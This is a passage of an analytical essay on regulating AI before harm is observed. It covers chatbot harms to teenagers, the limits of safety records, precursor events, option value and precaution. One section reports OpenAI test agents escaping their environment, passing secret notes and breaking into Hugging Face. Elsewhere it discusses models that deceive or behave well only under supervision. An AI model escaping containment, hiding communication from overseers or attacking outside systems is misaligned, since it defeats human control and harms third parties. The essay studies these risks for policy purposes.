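Responsibility for harm is also easier to trace with a chatbot than with social media. OpenAI's model wrote every reply that Raine received, whereas on Instagram thousands of strangers may contribute to a girl's dislike of her body, and the platform can say that it wrote none of their posts. Because one model writes all the replies, researchers could change one of its traits at a time, such as how readily it agrees, and test the effect. But they can only test a model that is still available. Bowen Wan died after allegedly following ChatGPT's plan to stop her epilepsy medication.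 When her parents sued OpenAI, the company pointed out that she had used a model it had since withdrawn.

Mansfield and colleagues foresaw much of this. They warn against what they call monocausal technological determinism, meaning the habit of treating a technology as a single force that explains a trend by itself. In their view, counting the hours young people spend with AI would be an even worse measure than counting hours on social media, because AI will be part of so many other products. They advise researchers to:

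- begin by interviewing and observing young people to learn which kinds of AI they meet;
- draw a diagram of what might affect both AI use and mental health before analysing any data;
- use recorded behaviour, which users can donate by exercising their legal right to a copy of their own data;
- randomly assign changes that are safe to test, such as content filters or lessons in using AI;
- include children in poorer countries, whom earlier research largely left out.

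They also want reviews that researchers update as new findings arrive. Two of the six disclose that they were contributing to the Center for Open Science's project with Meta. Their hope for closer collaboration with companies depends partly on trusting Meta, but their advice on method doesn't.

The plan's order is a problem because doing interviews, then observational studies, then experiments could take most of a decade, and two in five British children aged 7 to 12 were already using generative AI when Mansfield's team wrote. Researchers could start some of the later steps now by using logs and randomly assigning features, if companies agreed or the law required it.

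### Laws that did not wait

Legislators have regulated chatbots without waiting for such studies. Utah and New York had chatbot rules by the end of 2025, according to ConsumerAffairs. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 243 in October 2025, two weeks before OpenAI published its estimates. The law requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a protocol for conversations about suicide and to refer users at risk to crisis services. At least every three hours, companies must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break and that the chatbot is not a person. China's national rules on AI services that imitate human interaction took effect in July 2026.

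The evidence behind the American measures was mostly individual cases. State Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote California's law, cited teenagers' deaths, and Megan Garcia campaigned for it. Other officials have also relied on the social media record. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote to AI companies after reports that Meta had allowed its chatbots to flirt with children. At the time, Illinois Attorney General Kwame Raoul blamed social media for part of a "devastating mental health crisis" among young people and said the full impact of AI-generated content on them was "likely still unknown" (RiverBender's *Attorney General Raoul Leads 44 States*). His statement resembles the argument from premises 1 and 2, except that he treats the harm from social media as established.

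Individual cases are enough to justify some of these rules. Referring a suicidal user to a crisis line has few downsides and would be worthwhile even if chatbots prevented as many deaths as they caused. A ban on chatbots for everyone under 18 would need stronger evidence, because it would remove whatever relief from loneliness they provide, and trials so far have not shown whether it would do more harm than good.

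From July 2027, California's law will also require companies to report each year how many crisis referrals they made. That count will have the same flaw as OpenAI's figure of 1.2 million. Referrals could rise because more users are in danger, because more people are using chatbots, or because the software has become better at recognizing when a user is in danger.

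## Harms that cannot be learned about by watching for them

Crisis referrals and deaths among chatbot users recur, so researchers could eventually learn from them even if today's counts are poor. Premise 3 is about harms that would not recur in time for anyone to learn from them.

### Frequent, rare and one-off harms

How much observation can teach depends on how often a harm happens and whether people can correct course afterwards.

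| How often the harm occurs | Example from AI | What people can learn by watching |
|---|---|---|
| Frequently | Scams that use cloned voices | How common it is, what causes it and whether a remedy works |
| Rarely but repeatedly | An AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down a hospital | Something from each case, but the rate only after many years |
| Once | Loss of control over AI systems | Little or nothing in time to use it |

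According to Bommasani and colleagues' summary of the 2025 International AI Safety Report, the evidence of harm is already clear for scams, sexual images made without consent, biased outputs and privacy violations, and unclear but growing for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Even people who oppose restricting AI models in advance take the risk of AI-enabled hacking seriously. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, the Princeton researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan write that hospitals, schools and power grids "will be at real risk" from AI-assisted cyberattacks.

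Some dangers belong in more than one row, depending on their scale. Investigators could trace a biological attack that killed ten people, and governments could tighten controls in response, but an engineered pandemic might leave nobody able to do either.

### What a clean record rules out

AI has not yet caused a catastrophe. To see how reassuring that is, suppose that every year carries the same independent chance, p, of a catastrophe. The chance of n clean years in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually ask how large p could be before a clean record became too surprising, meaning that it would happen less than 5 percent of the time:

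(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n when n is large

If a harm has not occurred in ten years, its annual risk could still be as high as about 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. After four years, roughly the time since ChatGPT's release, the limit is 53 percent. These figures are upper bounds rather than estimates, so the true risk may be far lower.

| Annual risk of catastrophe | Chance of ten clean years | Chance of at least one catastrophe in a century |
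|---|---|---|
| 26% | 5% | almost 100% |
| 10% | 35% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 90% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 10% |

The last two rows matter most for policy. A decade without a catastrophe is almost as likely at an annual risk of 1 percent as at 0.1 percent, so it does little to show which risk is the real one. Yet over a century, catastrophe is more likely than not at the higher risk and fairly unlikely at the lower one. Showing by observation alone that the annual risk is below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe.

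Software engineers met this problem long before chatbots. Regulators wanted critical aircraft systems to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. The figure sounds absurdly strict, but across 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years it still leaves about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how anyone could show that a program was that reliable. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, they derived a simple rule:

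chance of surviving a further time t = clean time so far ÷ (clean time so far + t)

If a system has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance that it will run for another 1,000 without one is only one half. To have the same confidence in a billion failure-free hours, an observer would first have to watch it run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. By the same rule, ten years without an AI catastrophe would leave a 1 in 11 chance of a catastrophe in the eleventh year.

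Most people start with some opinion, and someone with good reasons to think the risk is tiny will reach a much lower figure. But then nearly all of the reassurance comes from those reasons, and the clean record adds little. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of engineers who want a program to run for a million hours without failing but can test it for only a thousand. To conclude that it will, the engineers essentially have to believe so before the test begins.

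Instead of waiting years, an AI developer might be able to run a model through millions of simulated tasks in a week. Cheaper computing has made this kind of testing easier. But Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, point out that other doubts matter more as tests grow longer, such as whether the testing equipment can be trusted. They also deny having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. A million simulated tasks could bound the rate of a failure that the simulation can produce, but not the rate of one that arises only when a model deals with real people, money or computers.

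### When each new model changes the hazard

The calculations so far assume the hazard stays the same, but developers keep replacing their models with more capable ones. Ten years without harm from models that could not have helped to make a weapon provide no evidence about the risk from a model that could.

Even a small change to a program can make its past record a poor guide to its reliability. When programmers fix a fault they may introduce another, and Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much a bad fix could reduce reliability. They see no way to regain confidence except to run the program for a long time without a failure arising from the fix. They also know of no good measure of how similar two programs are, so engineers cannot say how much of an old program's record applies to a new one.

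A developer might rely instead on its methods, which have produced safe models every time so far. If each new product has the same unknown chance of being safe, and the observer again starts with no opinion, the expected chance that the next one is safe after n successes in a row is:

(n + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

If nine models have been safe, the formula gives the tenth a 10 in 11 chance, or 91 percent, of being safe. Littlewood and Strigini think its assumptions are probably too optimistic, because the next product usually differs from the earlier ones.

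The space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before it broke apart on its tenth launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) say in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the earlier successes were one reason engineers neglected safety warnings. By the zero-failure calculation, nine successful launches could not rule out a 28 percent risk of disaster per launch. Even the 24 missions completed by the whole shuttle fleet could not rule out a 12 percent risk.

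The morning of the launch was also unusually cold. The presidential commission on the Challenger accident blamed the failure of a seal in a booster rocket. Seals had come back damaged from several earlier flights, so the record was clean only in the sense that no shuttle had exploded.

Casper and colleagues warn that a narrow focus on empirical evidence would be "the exact way" to lead AI to its own Chernobyl. The Challenger disaster supports a weaker claim, that a shuttle can fly successfully nine times and still be seriously dangerous. It gives no reason to treat success as a bad sign, because people remember Challenger for ending badly, while many other machines with clean records worked safely until they were retired.

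### Whether survivors see a biased record

Some researchers think a record of survival is even less informative than these calculations imply. A catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it, so anyone looking back will find that none has happened, however dangerous the world is.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, illustrate this with a volcanic eruption that has a 50 percent chance of happening in a given period and leaves humanity a 10 percent chance of survival. Of 1,000 planets like Earth, about 500 would have an eruption, and people would survive on 50 of those and on the 500 planets without one. Only 50 of the 550 inhabited planets, or 1 in 11, would have an eruption in their past. Survivors who took that figure as the risk would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. The deadlier the eruption, the larger the error, and for events that would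 certainly kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues say we should have "no confidence" in estimates based on history.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that proponents of the anthropic shadow overlook that survival is evidence about risk. If eruptions happened in half of all periods on dangerous planets and in one period in 11 on safer ones, people would survive ten periods on about 0.25 percent of the dangerous planets and 43 percent of the safer ones. Anyone who finds that their species has lasted that long therefore has strong evidence of living on a safer planet.

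The two effects cancel exactly. If eruptions have a chance p in each period and people survive each one with a chance q, the probability of a history with k eruptions in n periods, none of them fatal, is proportional to:

p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k) × q^k

The last factor does not contain p, so once the survivors have counted the eruptions, the fact that none was fatal is not evidence for one value of p over another. The best-supported value is the observed frequency, k ÷ n. Thomas adds that a Martian who studied Earth's history would reach the same estimate, even though a fatal eruption on Earth would not have prevented the Martian from existing.

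Thomas's argument is stronger, because people should reason from the evidence they have, regardless of whether they could have had different evidence. He admits that part of his case depends on how people should reason about their own place in the world, which philosophers still dispute. The disagreement makes little practical difference for AI. Ćirković and colleagues were mainly concerned with natural hazards, whose geological records cover millions of years. Even on Thomas's view, a decade without an extinction is like ten coin tosses that all land tails, which is some evidence that heads is unlikely but cannot exclude a 26 percent chance of heads on each toss.

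### Whether smaller failures will come first

The main objection to premise 3 is that large AI harms will not arrive without warning. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody gives a machine an important job until it has performed reliably in less important ones. They call this "a fundamental feature of how organizations adopt technology". In their example, a robot told to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

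The history of self-driving cars supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Cruise, which put its cars on the road more aggressively than its rival Waymo and had worse safety results, lost its licence and fell behind. Crashes gave the public and regulators a reason to act while the number of cars was still small. But Narayanan and Kapoor concede that social media went differently, because it is much harder to blame a product for a teenager's depression than for a crash.

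The argument works better for accidents caused by systems that an organisation chooses to adopt than for deliberate attacks. As Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge, an attacker can skip the slow process of organisational adoption. A terrorist group would not first try out its methods in harmless settings where regulators could watch.

A system might also behave well in minor jobs because it is supervised, and badly once it has more power. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that researchers have seen some deception in leading models, but treat it as an engineering problem that developers can detect and fix. They may be right, but if they are not, good behavior in minor jobs would be the weakest evidence of safety for the most dangerous systems.

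Their preferred answer is resilience, meaning preparation that limits the damage when something goes wrong. Resilience could support premise 3 better than their claim about warnings does. A hospital with working backups can survive a cyberattack and learn from it, and screening orders for synthetic DNA could stop some biological attacks whether or not the attacker used AI. Good preparation could turn some one-off harms into rare but repeated ones that people can learn from, though not harms that nobody knows how to contain.

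### How nuclear power and aviation use near misses

Engineers can learn about reactor safety without a meltdown by studying precursor events, which are smaller failures or near misses that share part of the causal path of a larger accident.

An invented example shows how much this helps. Suppose that across a country's reactors, cooling pumps fail ten times a year. One time in 100, the backup pump fails too, and one time in 100 after that, the operators cannot restore cooling before the reactor core is damaged. The expected number of accidents is:

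10 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year

That is one accident in a thousand years, so the country could watch for accidents for decades without learning whether the estimate was right. But in a single decade, engineers would see about 100 pump failures and perhaps one backup failure. If they saw ten backup failures instead, they would know the risk was much higher than they had thought, even though no accident had happened.

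The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses this approach. When equipment at a reactor malfunctions seriously, its analysts estimate how likely core damage was, given what had already gone wrong. They classify the event as a precursor if that probability was at least one in a million. Pilots and air traffic controllers can report mistakes and near misses confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. An analyst who receives several reports of crews misreading the same instrument can issue a warning before the error causes a crash.

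The method depends on knowing the steps that lead to an accident, and it becomes unreliable if the safeguards fail together. A flood that disables the main pump may also disable the backup, so multiplying the pumps' separate probabilities of failure would badly understate the risk. Software can have the same problem. In experiments that Littlewood and Strigini cite, separate teams wrote versions of the same program so that one version could compensate for errors in another. Reliability improved, but by much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently, partly because the same inputs were difficult for all of them.

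AI safeguards could be even more closely linked. If an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) is skilled enough to get past one security barrier, the same skill may get it past the next. A developer that had seen only the outer barrier fail could not safely assume that the inner ones would hold.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance* (Hendrix, 2026), Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and said an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole attack. A few days later, OpenAI identified the attackers as its own models. For the test, OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks.

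The break-in looks like a precursor to a loss of control, because the agents got past technical barriers, coordinated through unapproved channels, and damaged the security of an organisation outside the test. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for the company and the world. But the agents may only have been trying to do well in the test, which is far from an attempt to gain lasting power over people. The models also had fewer safeguards than the versions sold to the public. However, the public may eventually get models this capable without those safeguards, because OpenAI expects many other models, including openly available ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon, and outsiders can often strip the safeguards from an open model.

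Narayanan and Kapoor can point to the break-in as a smaller failure that came before any catastrophe. But it also exposes a gap in their argument, because they expect people to grant AI systems access to important things gradually, and these agents took access nobody had granted, before their developer had finished testing them.

The break-in also followed warning signs, as the agents had been passing secret notes for months (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*). OpenAI either missed the notes or saw them and did too little to prevent the attack. As with the damaged seals on the shuttle, a warning sign is useful only if someone notices it, understands it and acts before the larger failure.

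OpenAI responded by promising stricter requirements on its models' behaviour throughout their development, more isolated test environments, less internet access and tighter control over model weights. It also said it was using much more computing power to monitor the reasoning that models write out as they work, so that it could intervene sooner. In late August it published two technical reports on the incident (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*). Anthropic, a rival developer, paused some of its training around the same time.

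Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that Hugging Face could not use the leading models from OpenAI or Anthropic to defend itself and had to turn to Chinese ones. Frustration over this led Nvidia and more than 40 other companies and organisations to form an alliance to share open security tools. Their complaint fits Kapoor and Narayanan's warning that restricting AI models can leave defenders worse off.

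These measures fall short of what nuclear and aviation regulators would expect after a near miss. The company whose agents caused the break-in held most of the evidence. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked for the agents' records in a post on X, according to *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute* (Ticong, 2026). A reactor operator could not choose whether to hand over its records, and a legal duty to report incidents would leave AI companies with less choice about theirs.

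The promised changes also do not show that the problem is fixed. By Littlewood and Strigini's reasoning, confidence in a fix comes from a long period without failure. OpenAI will keep replacing its models during that period, and a more capable agent might escape a test environment that contained the previous one.

For premise 3, the break-in weakens the claim that a loss of control would come without warning, since at least one path towards it has already produced visible failures. It weakens the claim about an AI-assisted biological attack much less. A would-be attacker who asks a chatbot for help and then gives up causes no outbreak for doctors to investigate. The only trace may be a conversation on a company's servers, and if the attacker ran an open model on a private computer, there may be no trace that anyone else could find.

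## Deciding before the evidence arrives

If a harm may come without a useful warning, a government has to decide whether to regulate before it knows how dangerous the technology is. Economists have a theory of such decisions, in which learning takes time and some losses are permanent. They developed it for decisions about wilderness and forests, but it is also relevant to premise 4, the claim that waiting can lead to greater losses than acting early.

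"Waiting" can mean two opposite things. A legislator who waits for evidence about AI usually lets companies release their products in the meantime, but an economist who recommends waiting usually means delaying the irreversible step, which for AI would be the release itself.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Orben takes up David Collingridge's dilemma, that people can easily change a technology only before they know what harm it will do. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), Collingridge doubted that better forecasting could solve this. He advised governments to prefer choices whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct cheaply.

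The economist Joshua Gans describes a similar trap in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). Military needs shaped the early choice of nuclear reactor designs, and the industry kept those designs although others might have been safer or more efficient. Gans fears that AI developers will also concentrate on a few designs, leaving no better alternative when regulators discover a harm. He therefore wants governments to fund research on neglected designs. This would ease the later stage of Collingridge's dilemma without requiring anyone to predict the harm.

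### What it is worth to keep a choice open

Suppose a government can build on a wilderness now or decide next year. Building now would permanently destroy the wilderness, while waiting would let the government decide when it knows more about what the wilderness is worth. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that a cost-benefit analysis that ignores this difference is biased towards building. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, called the bias towards irreversible decisions the "irreversibility effect".

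The worth of keeping the choice open is its option value. Anthony Fisher restated the theory in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997), and his formula for the second period amounts to:

option value = average result if the government chooses after learning − result of the best choice it could make without learning

Option value is never negative, because a government can always ignore what it learns. It also doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. Analysts overlook it when they replace an uncertain future with its average, as Fisher admits he had done.

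*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that the irreversibility effect holds more widely than economists had recognized, but fails when people are very unwilling to trade consumption now for consumption later. Fisher stresses that postponing a decision has value only because the decision maker expects to learn something in the meantime.

### A worked example

Suppose full use of a new technology yields benefits of 10 in each of two periods. There is a 10 percent chance that it is dangerous. If it is, the first period of full use causes a permanent loss of 200, and people stop using it. Ignoring interest, deploying it now is worth:

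10 + (0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × 200) = 10 + 9 − 20 = −1

If tests during the first period would reveal whether the technology is dangerous, a government that holds it back gives up the first 10 but can use the results to deploy it only if it is safe, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. If only actual use can reveal the danger, the government learns nothing by holding it back. Deploying it in the second period would then be worth 10 − 20 = −10, so the best choice is never to use it, which is worth 0. The option value is therefore 9 if tests can reveal the danger and 0 if only use can.

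A pilot at 5 percent of full scale might instead show whether the harm is real. The pilot yields benefits of 0.5. If the harm grows in proportion to use, its expected loss is 0.1 × 10 = 1. But if any use can cause the whole loss, the expected loss is still 20.

| Choice in the first period | How people learn the truth | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy fully | Through full use | 10 + 9 − 20 = −1 |
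| Hold back | Through tests | 9 |
| Hold back | They don't, because only use reveals it | 0 |
| Pilot at 5 percent | Through the pilot; harm scales with use | 0.5 − 1 + 9 = 8.5 |
| Pilot at 5 percent | Through the pilot; the loss comes whole at any scale | 0.5 − 20 + 9 = −10.5 |

The danger is the same in every row, but the rows differ in where the information comes from and how much harm people risk to get it.

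Waiting can be better even when deploying now would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. If the chance of danger were 7 percent, deploying now would be worth 5.3, but waiting for the tests would be worth 9.3. Deploying now is better only if the chance of danger is below 5 percent. So showing that a product is likely to do more good than harm isn't enough to show that a company should release it today.

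On these numbers, tests must detect at least 53 percent of dangerous technologies to be worth waiting for. If they detected 80 percent and never raised a false alarm, holding back would be worth 5.2. If they detected only half, the risk after a clean result would still be too high to justify deployment, so waiting for the tests would gain nothing.

Pilots have a similar weakness. The example assumes that a pilot at 5 percent scale always reveals the danger. If the pilot had only a 5 percent chance of revealing it, an uneventful pilot would reduce the estimated chance of danger from 10 percent to about 9.5 percent, which is still too high to justify full use. A pilot with several thousand users could show whether a chatbot makes people moderately lonelier, but detecting a slight rise in the suicide rate would take millions of users.

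A pilot would suit a new chatbot feature for teenagers if withdrawing the feature would stop most of its harm. It would be unsuitable for testing whether a model can help someone start a pandemic, because a single successful user might cause one.

### Two economic models of AI adoption

The same question about the source of information explains why two economic models of AI give nearly opposite advice.

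*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, models an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to have disastrous uses, some sectors will be unable to switch back, and the damage they suffer grows with the technology's abilities. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of schools that adopt chatbots and then cannot get rid of them, even after it becomes clear that students are learning less.

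In their model, society learns simply as time passes. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, no matter how many sectors have adopted the technology. They justify this assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognize many misuses before adoption is widespread.

Adoption should therefore start slowly and speed up later. In one illustration, Acemoglu and Lensman set the chance that the technology is disastrous at 20 percent, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. They assume that a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average to arrive. It would cost each sector that uses the technology between one and five times its output, and half of those sectors could not switch back. Under these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 percent.

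In the model, a faster-growing technology should be adopted more slowly, partly because the damage grows along with the technology. At the model's discount rate of 4 percent, a permanent loss that starts at 1 a year and grows by 2.6 percent a year is equivalent to losing about 71 today. If it grows by 3.8 percent a year, it is equivalent to losing 500. The benefits of a fast-growing technology also lie mostly in the distant future, so a delay of a few years gives up only a small share of them. If the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth instead justifies faster adoption.

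The figures of 40 and 60 years are illustrations rather than forecasts. Acemoglu and Lensman's formula implies that no sector should adopt the technology for roughly the first 18 years in the slower case and 9 in the faster one. The wait results partly from their assumption that the new technology starts out no better than the old. They say economists are hugely uncertain about the right numbers, and that faster adoption could be best if regulation prevented misuse.

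Acemoglu and Lensman's argument about companies depends less on these numbers. A company that bears only part of the damage will adopt the technology too early. The most dangerous uses may come first, since a social media platform could profit from AI-generated disinformation that damages democracy. A uniform tax on AI would slow adoption in every sector but could not change the order in which sectors adopt it. They show that a separate tax for each sector could change the order, but regulators would need to know a great deal about the damage in each one. A simpler rule would let low-risk sectors decide freely when to adopt the technology and keep it out of high-risk sectors until it had proved fairly safe.

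Gans changes the assumption about learning. In his model, harm becomes visible only when people use AI, and the more they use it, the more likely a regulator is to notice. Suppose that AI yields 10 per period, that there is a 40 percent chance it also causes damage of 30 per period, and that the damage stops when use stops. Without any learning, full use would lose 2 per period on average. But one period of full use would reveal the truth, and the regulator could then continue only if AI was safe:

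−2 + (0.6 × 10) = 4

A government that expects AI to do more harm than good on average should therefore still adopt it to find out. The result changes if adoption is irreversible. With the same benefits and damage but a 35 percent chance of harm, it is then best to start at a little under half of full use.

The table shows how the chance to learn changes the best speed of AI adoption in Gans's model. An optimist is someone who would adopt AI based on what is known now, and a pessimist would not.

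| How people learn about harm | Adoption can be reversed | Adoption cannot be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Only by using AI | Faster | Slower for optimists; often faster for pessimists |
| By testing, without using it | No change | Slower for optimists; no change for pessimists |

Gans thinks testing works best when a product behaves the same way in the laboratory as in the world, as many drugs and building materials do. It works less well when people adapt to the product. A new social media algorithm might seem harmless in a short test but still change how people behave once everyone uses it. This spillover made social media hard to study, and is a good reason to expect that tests alone will not settle whether chatbots harm education or friendships.

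Gans also discusses the 2023 open letter that called on AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. In an opinion article, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), he recommends small experiments instead of a pause. But this advice fits his model badly, because in the model a small deployment rarely reveals a harm. Small experiments make more sense if researchers observe the users closely, as in a randomized trial. By the same reasoning, a six-month pause is more useful if laboratories spend it testing than if they only stop training.

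Neither model covers one-off harms well, because in both the damage is proportional to how widely people use AI. They therefore leave out the last row of the worked example, where a small pilot can cause the whole loss. For an AI system that could help one person make a weapon, access matters more than how many offices have adopted it.

The two kinds of learning can also be combined. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) includes both in one model, where advancing the technology and waiting each provide information, but advancing cannot be undone and waiting delays the gains.

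### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle, which has many versions, is environmental law's rule for acting before the evidence is complete. Under the weak version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, states should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures when damage could be serious or irreversible. The much stronger Wingspread Declaration, which a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists issued in 1998, calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity.

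In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts the weak version of the principle, agreeing that even a low risk may justify regulation. He objects that the strong version "leads in no direction at all". Regulation also creates risks, so a rule against creating any unproven risk would forbid regulating, doing nothing and every step in between.

Sunstein's point applies to chatbots for teenagers. A chatbot might push a suicidal boy towards killing himself, so the strong precautionary principle forbids releasing it. But withdrawing it might leave another boy with nobody to talk to, so the principle forbids that too. Sunstein thinks people miss this because they notice only some of the risks. They dislike losses more than they value equal gains, and they worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. The news is more likely to cover a suicide that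 followed months of conversation with a chatbot than one that a chatbot prevented.

Noah Sachs defends the strong version in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (2011). He argues that putting the burden of proof on companies makes it clear to them that they must research the risks of their products. His argument is good where such research is possible. In the worked example, a company that had to prove safety would run the tests, and society would gain 9. But if the danger would show up only in use, the company could never prove its product safe, so the ban would become permanent and society would lose the 8.5 it could have gained from a careful pilot.

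The five-premise argument for early AI rules relies only on the weak version of the precautionary principle. It concludes that lawmakers should not require observed harm before regulating. This is close to the wording of the Rio Declaration, and it leaves lawmakers free to compare the risks of regulating early with the risks of waiting.

### When to plan for the worst case

All the calculations so far depend on knowing the chance of danger. For some AI harms, nobody knows that chance or can work it out from the record, because even ten years without a catastrophe would be compatible with an annual risk of up to 26 percent. Economists call this kind of uncertainty Knightian, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921.

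In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), Sunstein starts with cases where the uncertainty has limits. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, a regulator can adopt it without knowing the exact benefit. Similar reasoning applies to the worked example, where deploying now loses on average whenever the chance of danger is above about 9.5 percent. If experts agreed only that the chance was between 12 and 40 percent, that would be enough to rule out immediate deployment. A range of 1 to 40 percent would not settle the decision, because it falls on both sides of that threshold.

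For such cases, some people recommend maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein illustrates it with an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. One option gives you either $100 or a bullet, and the other gives you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely each outcome is, the second option is plainly better.

Sunstein's *Maximin* (2020) says the maximin rule is generally "a terrible idea" for regulation. The rule would reject the 5 percent pilot in the worked example, which loses 9.5 if things go badly, even if the chance of danger were one in a million. But Sunstein accepts the rule in some circumstances, including some cases of Knightian uncertainty. In his earlier book *Laws of Fear*, he called it appealing when the possible outcomes are extremely bad.

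Sunstein takes the conditions for using maximin from the philosopher John Rawls:

- nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes;
- the people choosing care little about what they could gain beyond the safe option;
- the other options could lead to outcomes they can hardly accept.

Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic, since otherwise anyone could block anything by imagining a disaster.

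Whether these conditions hold for AI depends mostly on the second one. Someone who expects AI to cure major diseases cares a lot about the gains, and Sunstein warns that eliminating the worst case can also eliminate "miracles". A ban on all advanced AI therefore fails the second condition for most people. A narrower rule could meet it, such as one requiring developers to stop their models from explaining how to make a virus more contagious. Nearly all users would lose nothing they want, though some medical researchers might need special access.

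### Wildavsky's case for resilience

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky rejected much of this approach in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He thought people become safer mainly by trying things, making mistakes and correcting them. A society that permits nothing until someone has proved it safe wants what he called "trial without error", and so gives up the main way it learns. It also spends money on dangers that may never arrive. Wildavsky preferred resilience, by which he meant general resources, such as wealth and knowledge, that help people recover from whatever goes wrong. He accepted that prevention makes sense where people can predict a danger well and know how to stop it.

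In the worked example, if preparation improved resilience enough to halve the possible loss from 200 to 100, deploying now would be worth 10 + 9 − 10 = 9, the same as holding the technology back for perfect tests. The preparation would have its own cost, but it could also help against dangers unrelated to AI.

However, trial and error works only if somebody survives the error and learns from it. Wildavsky's argument is strong for ordinary chatbot harms and most cyberattacks, but weak for a loss of control, where nobody knows what preparation would halve the damage. People also have to be able to see their mistakes, and the experience with social media shows that they can fail to identify them even after years of trial.

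### What holding back can make permanent

Waiting permanently forfeits the first-period benefit of 10, although the example treats only the loss of 200 as permanent. If a medical AI system would have saved a patient this year, approving it next year does not help her. Sunstein points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in only one direction. Calling a harm irreversible therefore isn't enough to justify a precaution. The justification depends on how large the loss is and whether it keeps growing after people discover the mistake.

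Money spent on precautions can also be impossible to recover. The OECD points out that a policy may require equipment with only one use. A company that builds an age-checking system to comply with a law cannot get its money back if researchers later find the law was pointless. Option value can therefore favour delaying a rule as well as delaying a technology.

Rules can become hard to remove. Companies that have paid to comply may want a rule to stay because it keeps out new competitors, and a politician who repeals it risks being blamed for the next accident. Suppose there is a 7 percent chance that the technology is dangerous, so that holding it back for perfect tests is worth 9.3 and deploying it now is worth 5.3. If there is a 43 percent chance that a temporary ban will stay in force after the tests have shown the technology to be safe, the advantage of holding back disappears.

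Legislators can reduce that risk by writing an expiry date into the law, so the ban lapses unless they vote to renew it. The date has to fall after the evidence is due. If a ban on a chatbot feature ends after two years but the trial that would justify it takes four, legislators will have to vote again knowing little more than they did the first time.

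## Rules triggered by what a model can do

Legislators can tie a rule to a measurement instead of choosing an expiry date. For example, a town beside a river might decide to evacuate once the water reaches six metres. The water level is a leading indicator, meaning that it tends to change before the harm occurs. For AI, the usual indicators are how much computing power was used to train a model and what the model can do in tests.

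### From computing power to harm

An AI-assisted attack is the last of several steps. A developer first uses computing power, or "compute", to train a model, which gives the model capabilities. A capability provides uplift if people do a task better with the model than with the tools they already had. Someone then has to use that help to attempt something harmful, and succeed.

| Stage | What people can measure | Example of a rule that uses it |
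|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations in training | The EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations |
| Capability | What the model does in tests | OpenAI's thresholds for hacking |
| Uplift | How much better people do with the model | OpenAI's threshold for help with known biological weapons |
| Attempt | Suspicious requests and failed attacks | A company's policy of closing accounts |
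| Harm | Deaths, injuries and losses | A lawsuit for damages |

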